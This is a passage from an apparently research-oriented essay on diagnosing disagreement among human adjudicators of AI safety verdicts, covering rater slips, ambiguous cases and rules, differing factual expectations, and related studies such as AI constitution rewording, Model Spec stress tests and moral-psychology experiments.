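The researchers also tested whether they could recover a difference they had created themselves. They told GPT-4o to act as "Alice", who treats weapons as safe, and as "Bob", who treats drugs as safe. The concepts that appeared only in Alice's model were all about drugs, and those that appeared only in Bob's were all about weapons. But this was an easy test, because human adjudicators probably differ more subtly. A difference can also only show up if the vocabulary has a concept for it. For example, an adjudicator who approves schedules only for people with a doctor would look erratic if the vocabulary didn't include doctors.

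Another test checked whether the concepts in a fitted model affect the annotator's verdicts. The researchers took texts that an annotator had called unsafe and had GPT-4o remove or alter the concepts responsible for that label in the fitted model. If the annotator had relied on the same concepts, the label should have changed to safe. The fitted models and the annotators, which were again language models, gave the same verdict on most of the edited texts. But some edits were poor tests. In several, GPT-4o only added a note that the description was fictional and left the dangerous content in place.

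### What the models found in human ratings

Oesterling and colleagues then turned to DICES, a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. Users in these conversations were trying to provoke the chatbot. The raters judged whether its response was safe, even if the user had said something harmful. Safety experts supplied reference labels.

Some raters tended to choose "unsafe" when the user had behaved badly but the chatbot had responded safely. The researchers infer that these raters had mistakenly judged the whole conversation, which would make their verdicts rater error. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered these responses safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover them, so the researchers treat the disagreements as signs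 of an unclear policy.

Findings like these give a developer something to investigate, but the same patterns could have other causes. A rater who condemns a safe response to a harmful user may have misread the task, or she may have understood it and thought it was the wrong test. The disagreement about follow-up questions could be factual. Oesterling and colleagues observe that a follow-up question can lead to more conversation about a harmful topic. Some raters may expect this to happen often, while others expect the question to reveal what the user needs. If so, a new rule would make their labels match without settling who is right.

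The researchers also fitted models to the majority verdicts of groups defined by age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot spoke warmly about the wonders of nature, then asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this change of subject unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters called the response unsafe, but those with a high school education or less called it safe.

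To check that the groups' distinctive rules weren't accidents of fitting, the researchers took the conversations that group A had called unsafe and group B had called safe. They calculated the share in which a rule found only in A's model applied and no rule common to both models did:

$$\text{URC}(A,B) = \frac{\text{disagreements that only A's distinctive rules cover}}{\text{all cases that A calls unsafe and B calls safe}}$$

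A value of 1 means A's distinctive rules account for all these disagreements, and 0 means they account for none. The researchers report that distinctive rules generally applied where groups disagreed. The value was low in some comparisons, such as those between white raters and other groups, where the distinctive rules often just redescribed conversations that both groups considered unsafe. But the researchers had fitted the rules to verdicts on the same 350 conversations, so some rules may match the disagreements by chance.

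### Why the disagreement about tea may be factual

Oesterling and colleagues present these group differences as examples of value pluralism, although they don't claim that belonging to a group causes anyone's values. But the raters' verdicts don't establish that their values differ. College-educated raters may think it more likely that a cough is a symptom of something serious, or that a person who gets a home remedy from a chatbot will put off seeing a doctor. Evidence could show whether they are right. Or they may think that a chatbot shouldn't give health advice even when the risk is tiny, in which case evidence about coughs wouldn't change their verdicts.

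Both explanations fit the same verdict and would produce the same rule. The weights in the other kind of model are ambiguous in the same way. A heavy weight on "drug consumption methods" could mean that an annotator thinks harm is likely or that she thinks it would be serious.

Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what annotators disagree about but not why. They suggest that future work examine whether the reasons are different values, experiences or assessments of risk. Chen and Zhang's two scores also leave out factual beliefs, so a developer using either method could easily mistake a disagreement about facts for one of the other kinds.

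### Asking the same person twice

Another way to use verdicts is to show an adjudicator the same case again later without telling her it is a repeat. If her beliefs, values and reading of the case haven't changed, a different verdict suggests that one of the two was a slip. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, argue that researchers should measure how much annotators agree with themselves as well as with each other.

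When adjudicators answer the same question twice, the rate of changed answers can show whether slips could have caused a split. Suppose each adjudicator has a settled view but accidentally gives the opposite answer with probability e, independently each time. Her two answers to a yes-or-no question will then differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If 10 per cent of repeated answers change, e is about 5 per cent. Ten people who all favoured giving the man his schedule would then cast four or more no votes only about once in 800 cases, so slips would be very unlikely to explain a six-to-four vote.

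Xu and Jurgens cite several language tasks in which 25 per cent of answers change. At that rate, e is about 15 per cent, and a vote of six to four or closer would occur by accident about once in 22 cases. A developer who searched a thousand cases for the most divided ones would find dozens of these false splits.

Researchers can plan a study from the start so that people judge some cases twice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. The average change was at most a third of a point. The researchers also included pairs of identical responses, which had an obvious right answer, and annotators gave these the top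 score in 46 of 48 judgments.

Ratings of how good a response is may be less stable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used PRISM, an existing dataset of people's ratings of AI responses, and found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in which the same person had rated both. In 136 of these pairs, or about 20 per cent, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

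In 44 of the 136 pairs, the exchanges were identical, and the researchers read these to classify why the ratings had changed. They attributed only four of the changes to problems such as careless reading. In one of these, the same person gave ratings of 47 and 1 to a response that merely repeated the user's message. In 25 pairs, they thought the rater had no real preference. For example, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

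In another 14 pairs, there seemed to be good reasons for different ratings. One person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The researchers thought the last pair reflected a real preference that hadn't fully formed. These classifications are their interpretations, so the numbers are only a rough guide to how often people make mistakes.

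Discarding inconsistent raters can also change the result. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful requests are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings could be mechanical, since somebody who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, a developer who removed these raters as careless would make the verdicts stricter without having decided to.

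The delay between the two judgments also matters. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role. The expert did this three times, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. The divisions stayed fairly stable, but agreement between the labels was only 0.17 to 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The expert had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes. In two of the myths, the expert often began the same role one step earlier or later, which looks more like reinterpretation than carelessness. This is one person doing an unusual task, but it shows how a label can change because the person interprets the same text differently.

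People may also learn something between the two judgments. Participants in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) sometimes changed their ratings of AI responses after trying the advice or checking it elsewhere. A developer looking for slips should therefore leave enough time for adjudicators to forget their first answers, but not so much that they are likely to learn anything relevant.

Showing people the same case twice won't reveal a mistake they make consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and whose ratings could be very stable. The DICES raters who seem to have judged the whole conversation would probably do so again. A model fitted to hundreds of their verdicts can reveal such a habit, but an occasional slip will only make the model fit a little worse.

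## How do you test whether the case or the rule is unclear?

Showing adjudicators the same case twice can reveal slips. If researchers change one thing before showing it again, they can also find out what the verdicts depended on. They can fill a gap in the case description to test for case ambiguity, or change the guidance to test for rule ambiguity.

### Filling a gap both ways

Adjudicators first vote on the case as it stands, then describe what they assumed. The researchers should ask an open question, such as "How did you picture this man?", before showing any list of details, because a list would suggest assumptions the adjudicators hadn't made. The researchers can then list the details that people filled in differently and ask everyone about them. For the antidepressant case, the list might include whether a doctor is involved, how severe the man's depression was and how old he is.

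Next, the researchers write two versions of the message for each detail. In one, the man mentions that his doctor has approved the plan and sees him every month, and in the other, that no doctor knows about it. Each adjudicator gets one version at random and votes again. Seeing both versions would reveal which detail was being tested, and some adjudicators might change their votes because they thought they were supposed to. A third group should get the original message again, to show how many votes change even when the message doesn't.

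Ten people are too few for this. Suppose 60 per cent of the group with the original message vote yes, compared with 90 per cent of the group with the doctor's approval. With ten people in each group, that gap is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. With 50 in each group, it is about 3.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Even when a new version of the case really does change the votes, the result can mislead. If the new version made the man a twelve-year-old boy, everyone might vote no, although nobody had pictured a child. The new fact would end the disagreement by outweighing whatever had caused it. A doctor's approval can have the same effect. Ada and Bill both knew that the man was acting alone, but they disagreed about whether a schedule would lead him to skip his doctor. If the new version says that a doctor already sees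 him every month, that risk disappears and both vote yes, even though they hadn't disagreed about whether a doctor was involved.

If the missing detail caused the split, people's assumptions about it should match their original votes, and the panel should agree whichever version of the detail the researchers add. The table gives some possible results for a panel that first split six to four.

| Vote if a doctor approves | Vote if no doctor knows | Who had assumed a doctor was involved? | Likely source of the split |
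|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all yes | Nearly all no | Mostly the yes voters | The missing doctor |
| Nearly all yes | Still six to four | Both sides equally | Something else, which a doctor's approval outweighs |
| Nearly all yes | Still six to four | Mostly the yes voters | The missing doctor and something else |
| Still six to four | Still six to four | Anyone | Something else |

Adjudicators may invent an assumption after voting to justify their vote, so their votes on the new versions should count for more than the assumptions they report.

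### When a moral difference is a difference in reading

In a 1984 study of how children share rewards, the Israeli psychologist Mordecai Nisan traced one apparent moral difference to people's assumptions (summarised in Nisan and Koriat, 1989, *Moral justification of acts judged to be morally right*). City children divided a reward with a partner according to how much each had produced. Children from kibbutzim, collective communities where equality is a central norm, tended to divide it equally.

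What the children said suggested that the two groups' apparent disagreement about fairness came from different beliefs about who had tried harder. Both groups thought that rewards should depend on effort, but the city children took higher output as a sign of greater effort, while the kibbutz children assumed that everyone had tried equally hard.

This evidence depends on the children's own explanations. In a clarification test, researchers would tell both groups how hard each partner had worked. If Nisan was right, the groups would then agree, sharing equally when the partners had tried equally hard and unequally when they hadn't. If the kibbutz children still shared equally after hearing that one partner had worked twice as hard, they would be following a different principle from the other group.

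The explanation may also not apply to other groups. A later study, *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere*, compared children from three cultures. Those from a modern Western society shared rewards in proportion to productivity, while those from an African pastoralist society governed by elders didn't take merit into account. The study suggests that merit-based sharing may be a norm that varies with how a society is organised. But sharing behaviour alone can't show whether the children have different norms or make different assumptions about effort.

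Values can also influence what people assume. The kibbutz children may have assumed equal effort because they grew up with a norm of equality. Stating the effort would still end the disagreement, but that wouldn't show that the two groups had the same values.

### One detail can change others

Adding a line about a doctor changes what readers believe about the doctor, but it may also lead them to conclude that the man is sensible, that his depression was mild and that he is telling the truth. If they then vote yes, any of these beliefs could be the reason.

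Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, analyse this problem in political science. Researchers there often vary one attribute of an imaginary country to see whether it affects support for attacking it. But people who read that the country is a democracy also become more likely to picture it in Europe. Two versions are *information equivalent* if they give readers the same beliefs about the background:

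$$B_i(Z_i=1) = B_i(Z_i=0) \quad \text{for every } i$$

Here Z is the version that person i reads, and B is what she then believes about background features such as the country's location. If the two sides differ, a change in her answer may not measure the effect of the attribute the researchers care about. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because the text changes the background beliefs. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed scenario-based survey experiments and found signs that the researchers were aware of the problem in only 14 per cent of them.

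They predict these side effects by assuming that readers know roughly which things go together in the real world and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Suppose readers think that 30 per cent of the men who send messages like this have had severe depression, and that 20 per cent of the men with that history have a doctor's approval, compared with 60 per cent of the others. When readers learn that a doctor has approved the plan, the chance that the man has had severe depression falls to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.42), or 12.5 per cent. If they learn that he has no approval, it rises to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.28), or about 46 per cent. The researchers meant to vary only the doctor's approval, but they have also changed how likely each group of readers thinks it is that the man has had severe depression.

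A developer who only wants to know whether an extra line would get adjudicators to agree can ignore this. But a developer who turns the result into a rule, such as "give schedules to users whose doctors approve", is assuming that the approval itself produced the agreement. That rule would also cover a man with a doctor's approval and a history of severe depression, and few of the adjudicators had such a man in mind.

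Researchers can look for side effects with *placebo tests*, which ask both groups about things that should be the same in both versions. According to Dafoe and colleagues, a good placebo question asks about something that meets three conditions: the new text is likely to change readers' beliefs about it, those beliefs would affect their verdict, and the attribute under test doesn't actually cause it. "How likely is it that this man has been in hospital for depression?" meets all three. "How likely is it that someone will notice if he relapses?" fails the third, because monthly visits to a doctor would make that more likely.

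Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies in four survey experiments. Asking people to consider the scenario without thinking of real examples didn't work. Specifying background details worked for those details and others closely linked to them, but not for the rest. In the antidepressant case, both versions could specify that the man's depression was mild, but readers might still differ over how honest he is.

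The third remedy was to write a scenario in which chance decides the attribute. For example, the man's clinic might have too few doctors and hold a lottery for monthly appointments, which he wins in one version and loses in the other. Winning is not evidence that his depression is mild or that he has good sense. This design tended to reduce differences in all the background beliefs, but few real users will mention a lottery, and adjudicators may find it implausible.

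Researchers can also use these links between details to learn why a detail matters. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) proposes designs that provide or withhold information about a second factor. Suppose 60 per cent of adjudicators would give a schedule to a man of 40, but only 30 per cent would give one to a boy of 17. When both versions also mention a doctor's approval, the figures rise to 85 and 80 per cent. The effect of age shrinks from 30 points to 5, so age probably mattered mostly because of what adjudicators assumed about medical supervision.

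### Generating the questions

Researchers might not think to test the detail that matters, especially if they made the same assumption about it as most of the panel. *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) presents an early system that generates questions whose answers could change a moral verdict.

The researchers began by asking crowdworkers to read a short description of a situation, imagine that a colleague wanted advice about it, and write a question whose answer would improve that advice. Five people did this for each of 6,425 situations. At least two of the five wrote exactly the same question in only 10 per cent of the situations. Some questions differed only in wording. For "tipping people decently", three of the five asked about the quality of the service in different ways. Even so, a researcher who asks only one person what is missing will probably overlook something.

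Pyatkin and colleagues told the crowdworkers to avoid yes-or-no questions where possible, because they can be leading. In a case about offering someone coffee, for example, a crowdworker could ask "Who did you offer it to?" instead of "Do you intend to give it to a kid?", which introduces the idea of a child.

The researchers first trained a language model on the collected questions, then rewarded it for questions that mattered to the verdict. For each question it wrote, a second model invented one answer that would strengthen the initial judgment and one that would weaken it. Software merged each answer into the description. Delphi, an existing model of everyday moral judgment, then gave the probability that each new description was bad, acceptable or good. The reward was the distance between the two sets of probabilities:

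$$r = \mathrm{JSD}(P_w \,\|\, P_s)$$

P_w is Delphi's judgment after the weakening answer, and P_s is its judgment after the strengthening one. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, one when they don't overlap. Suppose Delphi gave an 80 per cent probability that giving the schedule was bad after one answer about the man's doctor, and an 80 per cent probability that it was good after the other, with the rest shared equally. The reward would be about 0.45. The reward for a question about the colour of the pills would be close to zero.

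Pyatkin and colleagues tested the questions by having people judge 500 situations and try to think of one answer that would support their judgment and one that would flip it. People could think of both for 44 per cent of the system's questions, compared with 34 per cent for the same model without the reward. Asking why the person acted that way reached 37 per cent, better than the model without the reward, so motives are a sensible place to start looking for missing details.

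A question that earns a high reward for changing Delphi's judgment may not change people's judgments, though. Another system in the study generated many questions and chose the one that changed Delphi's judgment most. The answers to its questions changed Delphi's judgment 33 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for ClarifyDelphi, but people could think of both kinds of answer for only 35 per cent of its questions. Most of the crowdworkers were in the United States, so ClarifyDelphi may also miss details that matter elsewhere.

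ClarifyDelphi searches for details that change a verdict, but those details don't always explain why a panel disagreed. The answer to "How old is he?" might change the verdict, but if everyone on the panel had pictured a man of about 40, his age can't be why they disagreed. A developer would do better to use such a system to add to the list of open details, then test the list on a panel.

More recent systems generate whole cases to find gaps in a rule. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) describes one for online communities that write instructions for their own chatbots. Part of the system looks for phrases with more than one meaning, such as "inappropriate language", and invents a message that the phrase may or may not cover. Members see how the bot would reply and vote on whether the reply is good. In a validation study, participants found these cases better than standard test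 cases at revealing disagreements and ways to improve the bot. A divided vote shows members where they disagree, but not whether they read the phrase differently or want different things from the bot.

### Applying a rule and giving an opinion

Adjudicators need to know if they are being asked to apply a set of rules, even where they disagree with it, or to give their own view. Röttger and colleagues (2022) call the first task *prescriptive* annotation and the second *descriptive* annotation. Disagreement about how to apply a rule suggests that the rule is unclear or that somebody made a mistake, but people giving their own views can disagree even if nothing is unclear.

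In the antidepressant case, a researcher could ask some adjudicators whether the rule against "personal medical advice" allows the assistant to give the schedule, and ask others whether the assistant should give it. If nearly everyone agrees that the rule forbids it but people disagree about whether that is right, the rule is clear and some of them dislike it. If people disagree about what the rule allows, its wording may be the problem. Using separate groups helps because someone who is asked both questions may read the rule as allowing the schedule because they want the man to have it.

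To check whether the rule's wording caused the disagreement, the researcher keeps the case the same and adds a definition. They tell half the adjudicators that a standard table counts as general information even if the user plans to follow it, and the other half that it counts as personal advice if the user plans to follow it. If nearly everyone in the first half then says the rule allows the schedule, and nearly everyone in the second half says it doesn't, the rule's wording caused the original disagreement.

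Survey researchers have run similar tests with ordinary questions. In an experiment by Schober and Conrad (1997), people answered questions about fictional situations, so the researchers knew the correct answers. Some interviewers had to follow a script, while others could explain what the terms meant. Explanations made little difference to accuracy when the situation clearly fitted the question, but raised it a great deal when the fit was unclear. They also made the interviews longer.

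Schober and Conrad could measure accuracy because the survey's terms had official definitions. "Personal medical advice" has no correct meaning for the standard table until the rule's author chooses one. A test can show that a definition would produce agreement, but not that it is the right one.

Asking readers what they would change can reveal which terms need defining. Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Voyager*, gave 24 people two AI bills they didn't know well. Most of the changes people proposed were really questions about how the bills would apply, such as what they covered and who would enforce them. Some of these questions may have come from the readers' inexperience rather than from faults in the bills, so a developer should also ask people who use the guidance every day.

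### Rewording an AI constitution

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested rule wording with language models in place of human adjudicators. They adapted 56 rules from a constitution that the AI company Anthropic published in 2023 for its Claude models. For cases, they used 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. The language models judged whether the chatbot's reply complied with a given rule.

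The researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

$$D = -\sum_y P(y) \log_2 P(y)$$

P(y) is the share of judges who gave answer y. With two possible answers, D runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when the judges are evenly divided. A vote of four to one gives 0.72, and three to two gives 0.97.

Five models from different families often disagreed. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half the conversations. For a rule that replies must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the models disagreed in more than 85 per cent of conversations.

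He and colleagues then tried two remedies. In the first, they left the rules unchanged and told all five models how to read them. They wrote twelve instructions based on principles that judges use to interpret laws, such as reading the words narrowly or reading them broadly in light of their purpose, and tested them on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. For each rule, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. Because the rules were chosen for causing so much disagreement without instructions, the instructions may look slightly more effective than they are.

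The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. He and colleagues created twelve interpreters by giving a single judge model each of the twelve reading instructions in turn. Another model then rewrote the rule to make the interpreters agree more. In one procedure, the rewriting model saw three conversations that had divided the interpreters and wrote ten new versions of the rule. The researchers kept the version with the lowest entropy and repeated the process for up to ten rounds. In the other procedure, they trained the rewriting model with rewards for agreement and for staying close to the original wording.

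The table shows the best revisions of the five most disputed rules, in shortened form, with their average entropy on the 5,000 conversations.

| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, independence and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
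| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large improvements in agreement, but they may have occurred partly because the rules now require something different. Three of the five revisions turn a duty to support something into a ban on violating it, which most ordinary replies satisfy. If a user asks for a bread recipe, for example, the reply plainly doesn't condone torture, but it isn't clear whether it has to "discourage and oppose" torture. Most of the seven people who compared the old and new wordings saw no substantial change of meaning in the revisions that He and colleagues selected. The researchers acknowledge,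 though, that opposing torture and not condoning it are different requirements.

Entropy can't distinguish a good rule from a useless one either. If all twelve interpreters decided that the bread recipe broke the rule because it did nothing to reduce global risks, the entropy would be zero, the best possible score. He et al. recognise that their method doesn't guarantee a revised rule will match its author's intentions. A developer could check this by first writing down the intended verdicts for some cases, then rejecting any revision that changes them.

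The results also come from language models, and human adjudicators may disagree about different words than models do. Twelve versions of one model probably also vary less than twelve people. The same experiment would work with people. Each person would be randomly assigned the old rule or the new one and decide whether the same reply complies.

### Contradictions and loose wording

A definition can't help when two clear rules require different things. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for both unclear wording and conflicts between rules in OpenAI's Model Spec.

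The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in conversations, and took 150,000 random pairs. Language models then wrote requests that would force an assistant to choose between the two values in a pair. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50 per cent on IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one value, bringing the total to more than 410,000 requests.

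Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and another model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each of two values. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value, used the larger one to measure disagreement, and counted 1.5 or more as high.

Models from different companies may disagree simply because the companies want different things, so it is more useful to compare five OpenAI models that were all supposed to follow the Model Spec. Three judge models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read the Spec and decided by majority vote whether each reply complied. In a random sample of requests, all five replies failed on 1.1 per cent of requests. Where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, this rose to 5.1 per cent. If five very different replies all break the rules, there may be no reply that follows them.

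Zhang, Sleight and colleagues read examples of these failures and found two kinds of problem. Some requests exposed a contradiction in the Spec between assuming that users have good intentions and restricting dangerous information. If a user might be a legitimate researcher, refusing can violate the first principle and answering can violate the second. Other requests exposed loose wording. In a conversation about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one reply stressed fairness and another stressed the market. Both violated the principle to "assume an objective point of view", but people can reasonably disagree about what an objective answer would be.

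Adjudicators can help tell these problems apart by judging a reply against each principle separately. If they agree that answering breaks one principle and that refusing breaks another, the principles conflict, and their author needs to decide which takes priority. If they disagree about whether the reply breaks a single principle, that principle probably needs a definition or an example.

The judge models disagreed fairly often. Each pair agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of 5,000 replies, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one example, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the assistant provided one. One judge model judged the reply compliant because it contained nothing false, while another judged it inaccurate because it left out well-established theories. The researchers checked such disagreements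 and attributed most to different interpretations of the Spec rather than mistakes.

This supports their claim that the Spec leaves room for interpretation, but it also makes the failure rates less certain. When all five replies fail, the Spec may be contradictory, or the judges may be reading it too strictly. Unlike He and colleagues, who reworded their rules to see whether the problem went away, this study did not reword the Spec. The stress tests are more useful for finding passages that need a clarification test than as a substitute for that test.

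Looking only for disagreement will also miss some unclear rules. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, but Zhang, Sleight and colleagues considered the request a conflict between the Spec's commitment to accuracy and its principle of presenting any point on a spectrum of opinion.

### Which details are worth adding?

One could object that this process never ends. After the doctor and the severity of the depression, a researcher could ask about the man's job, his marriage and the weather. Three details with two values each make eight versions of the case, and ten make 1,024, so testing every combination would soon become impractical.

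Researchers can test the details one at a time, which takes 20 versions for ten details, and then combine only the few that changed verdicts. They can stop when new details change the votes no more than showing the original message again does. If they test 20 irrelevant details at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about one will seem to matter by chance, so any detail that seems to matter needs a second test with new adjudicators.

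The list may be short. Pyatkin and colleagues found that ClarifyDelphi's first two questions generally covered the most important missing context. But they had to stop after three questions because the merged descriptions became less natural and the questions more repetitive, so this is only weak evidence.

The assistant must also be able to learn the detail during a real conversation. It can ask the man whether his doctor knows about the plan, but it can't find out whether he will relapse next spring. If adjudicators vote on a version in which he certainly won't relapse, they may all agree, but their verdict won't help an assistant that has to answer him without knowing whether he will. It is better to leave such a detail open.

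The wording of the new versions should respect this limit too. An assistant can learn only that the man says his doctor has approved the plan, not whether the doctor has. A panel that votes ten to nothing when told "his doctor has approved the plan" might split again when told "he says his doctor has approved the plan", because some members would doubt him. Adding more to his message couldn't settle that doubt, since he would have written the addition himself.

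## How do you find out whether adjudicators expect different consequences?

Even when everybody knows the man in the antidepressant case is acting alone, and nobody doubts what the rule means, adjudicators may expect different things to happen. Researchers can look for this in three ways. They can ask each adjudicator how likely particular consequences are. They can ask whether her verdict would change if a certain fact were true. Or they can give some panel members evidence about the consequences and see whether they vote differently afterwards.

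Psychologists call the beliefs about the world that people bring to a moral question their *informational assumptions*. Wainryb (1991), in *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments*, examined whether differences in these assumptions account for differences in moral judgment. Psychologists still disagree about whether the assumptions help cause the judgment or whether people judge first, by intuition, and then adopt beliefs that justify it. Yes voters and no voters would report different beliefs in either case, so a difference in beliefs isn't enough to show that factual beliefs caused the split.

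### Asking for probabilities under each action

A question such as "How risky is it to give him a schedule?" mixes two things, because an adjudicator may answer "very" if she thinks harm is likely or if she thinks it would be serious. It is better to name a consequence and ask only how often it would happen. Many people find it easier to count imaginary people than to state a probability, so the questions might read:

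- Imagine 100 men who send this message, all acting without a doctor. If the assistant gives them a schedule, how many will stop the pills abruptly within a month?
- If the assistant refuses and suggests that they see a doctor, how many will stop abruptly within a month?
- If it gives them a schedule, how many will go the next month without seeing a doctor?
- If it refuses, how many will go the next month without seeing one?

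The table shows answers that would fit Ada and Bill, the two adjudicators whose beliefs and weights differed.

| | With a schedule | After a refusal | Effect of the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada: stop abruptly | 20 | 70 | 50 fewer |
| Bill: stop abruptly | 25 | 45 | 20 fewer |
| Ada: see no doctor | 60 | 40 | 20 more |
| Bill: see no doctor | 65 | 25 | 40 more |

If the researchers had asked only what happens to men who get a schedule, Ada and Bill would have seemed to agree, because their answers to that question are never more than five apart. They disagree mainly about what men do after a refusal. An adjudicator reaches a verdict by comparing two actions, so the questions have to cover both.

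The list of consequences can also leave out the one that decides an adjudicator's vote. She might vote no because she expects men to post their schedules online, where people on other drugs will copy them. Researchers can find such omissions by first asking an open question, such as "What do you expect to happen if the assistant answers?", and adding the common replies to the list. They should leave example numbers out of the instructions, since people's estimates tend to move towards any number they have just seen.

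If yes voters and no voters give roughly the same answers, their expectations about those consequences probably don't explain their disagreement. A difference in their answers is harder to interpret. Suppose the no voters expect 40 more men in every 100 to skip the doctor, and the yes voters expect only 20 more. Those expectations might have led them to vote differently, or how they voted might have influenced their estimates.

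### When adjudicators don't believe the stated outcome

Researchers could try to avoid the problem by writing the consequences into the case, for instance by adding that the man will come off the drug safely if he gets a schedule. Moral psychologists have done this for decades. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Researchers expect participants to accept that pushing him will stop the trolley and save the five.

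People often don't accept the outcomes stated in a case. *Certain Outcomes, Uncertain Intuitions* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies with 968 participants, who replaced the stated outcomes with their own estimates of what was likely, even when told explicitly that an action would have a particular result. Those estimates influenced their moral judgments. *Decisions in moral dilemmas* (Shou and Song, 2017) reports two experiments with dilemmas similar to the two trolley cases. Participants thought the outcomes had different probabilities in the two dilemmas, and their estimates were associated with their choices. So some of the apparent moral difference between diverting a trolley and pushing a man may come from doubt that pushing him would stop the trolley.

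A story that Haidt, Bjorklund and Murphy used in 2000 gives more reason for doubt. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college, have sex once while travelling together. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret, and feel closer afterwards. Most people say this was wrong. When participants mentioned harm, the interviewers reminded them that there hadn't been any. By the end of the interviews, only 32 per cent said it was OK, and many of the others said they couldn't explain why it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this *moral dumbfounding*, which means holding on to a moral judgment without reasons to support it. On this view, people's beliefs about the consequences had little to do with their verdict.

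Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that participants had never believed the act was harmless. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the pair would keep their secret, 25 for the claim that their relationship wouldn't suffer, and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them. Every student rated at least one part of the story 40 or lower.

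In a second study, the researchers interviewed 28 students, following the original procedure fairly closely. Twenty-one said the act was not OK. The interviewer read 19 of them a list of reassuring facts, ending with the statement that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of them changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons that disapproving students picked from a list of five possible harms fell from two to 0.3. At some point in the interview, 15 of the 21 also chose a statement that they had no strong reason and just felt that the act was wrong.

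The interviewer then asked whether they could believe that there would be no bad consequences. All 21 said no, so they still expected harm even though they had stopped mentioning it. When the interviewer pointed out this inconsistency, most said that they had felt pressure to drop their reasons or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if nobody could be harmed.

An adjudicator may do the same when a case says that the man will be fine. She may leave harm out of her explanation because the researchers have apparently ruled it out, but still vote according to what she expects to happen. Anyone who adds an outcome to a case should therefore ask adjudicators afterwards whether they believed it.

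Another reason not to state outcomes as certain is that some people object to the risk itself. Twelve of the 21 students who disapproved said the act was wrong because it *could* have harmed the pair emotionally. That objection still applies if no harm occurs, just as drunk driving is reckless even when the driver gets home safely. Telling a panel that this man came off his pills without trouble won't help much if some members object to the risk the assistant took. A statement about risk, such as "two in every 100 men like him relapse", is closer to what the assistant could know when it answers.

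### The same belief on both sides

Royzman and colleagues' second study also shows why researchers can't assume that a belief caused a verdict just because it fits the verdict. These are the students' answers to the two questions about harm.

| | Disapproved (21) | Did not disapprove (7) |
|---|---|---|
| Could not believe the relationship would be unharmed | 19 | 1 |
| Could not believe there would be no bad consequences | 21 | 5 |

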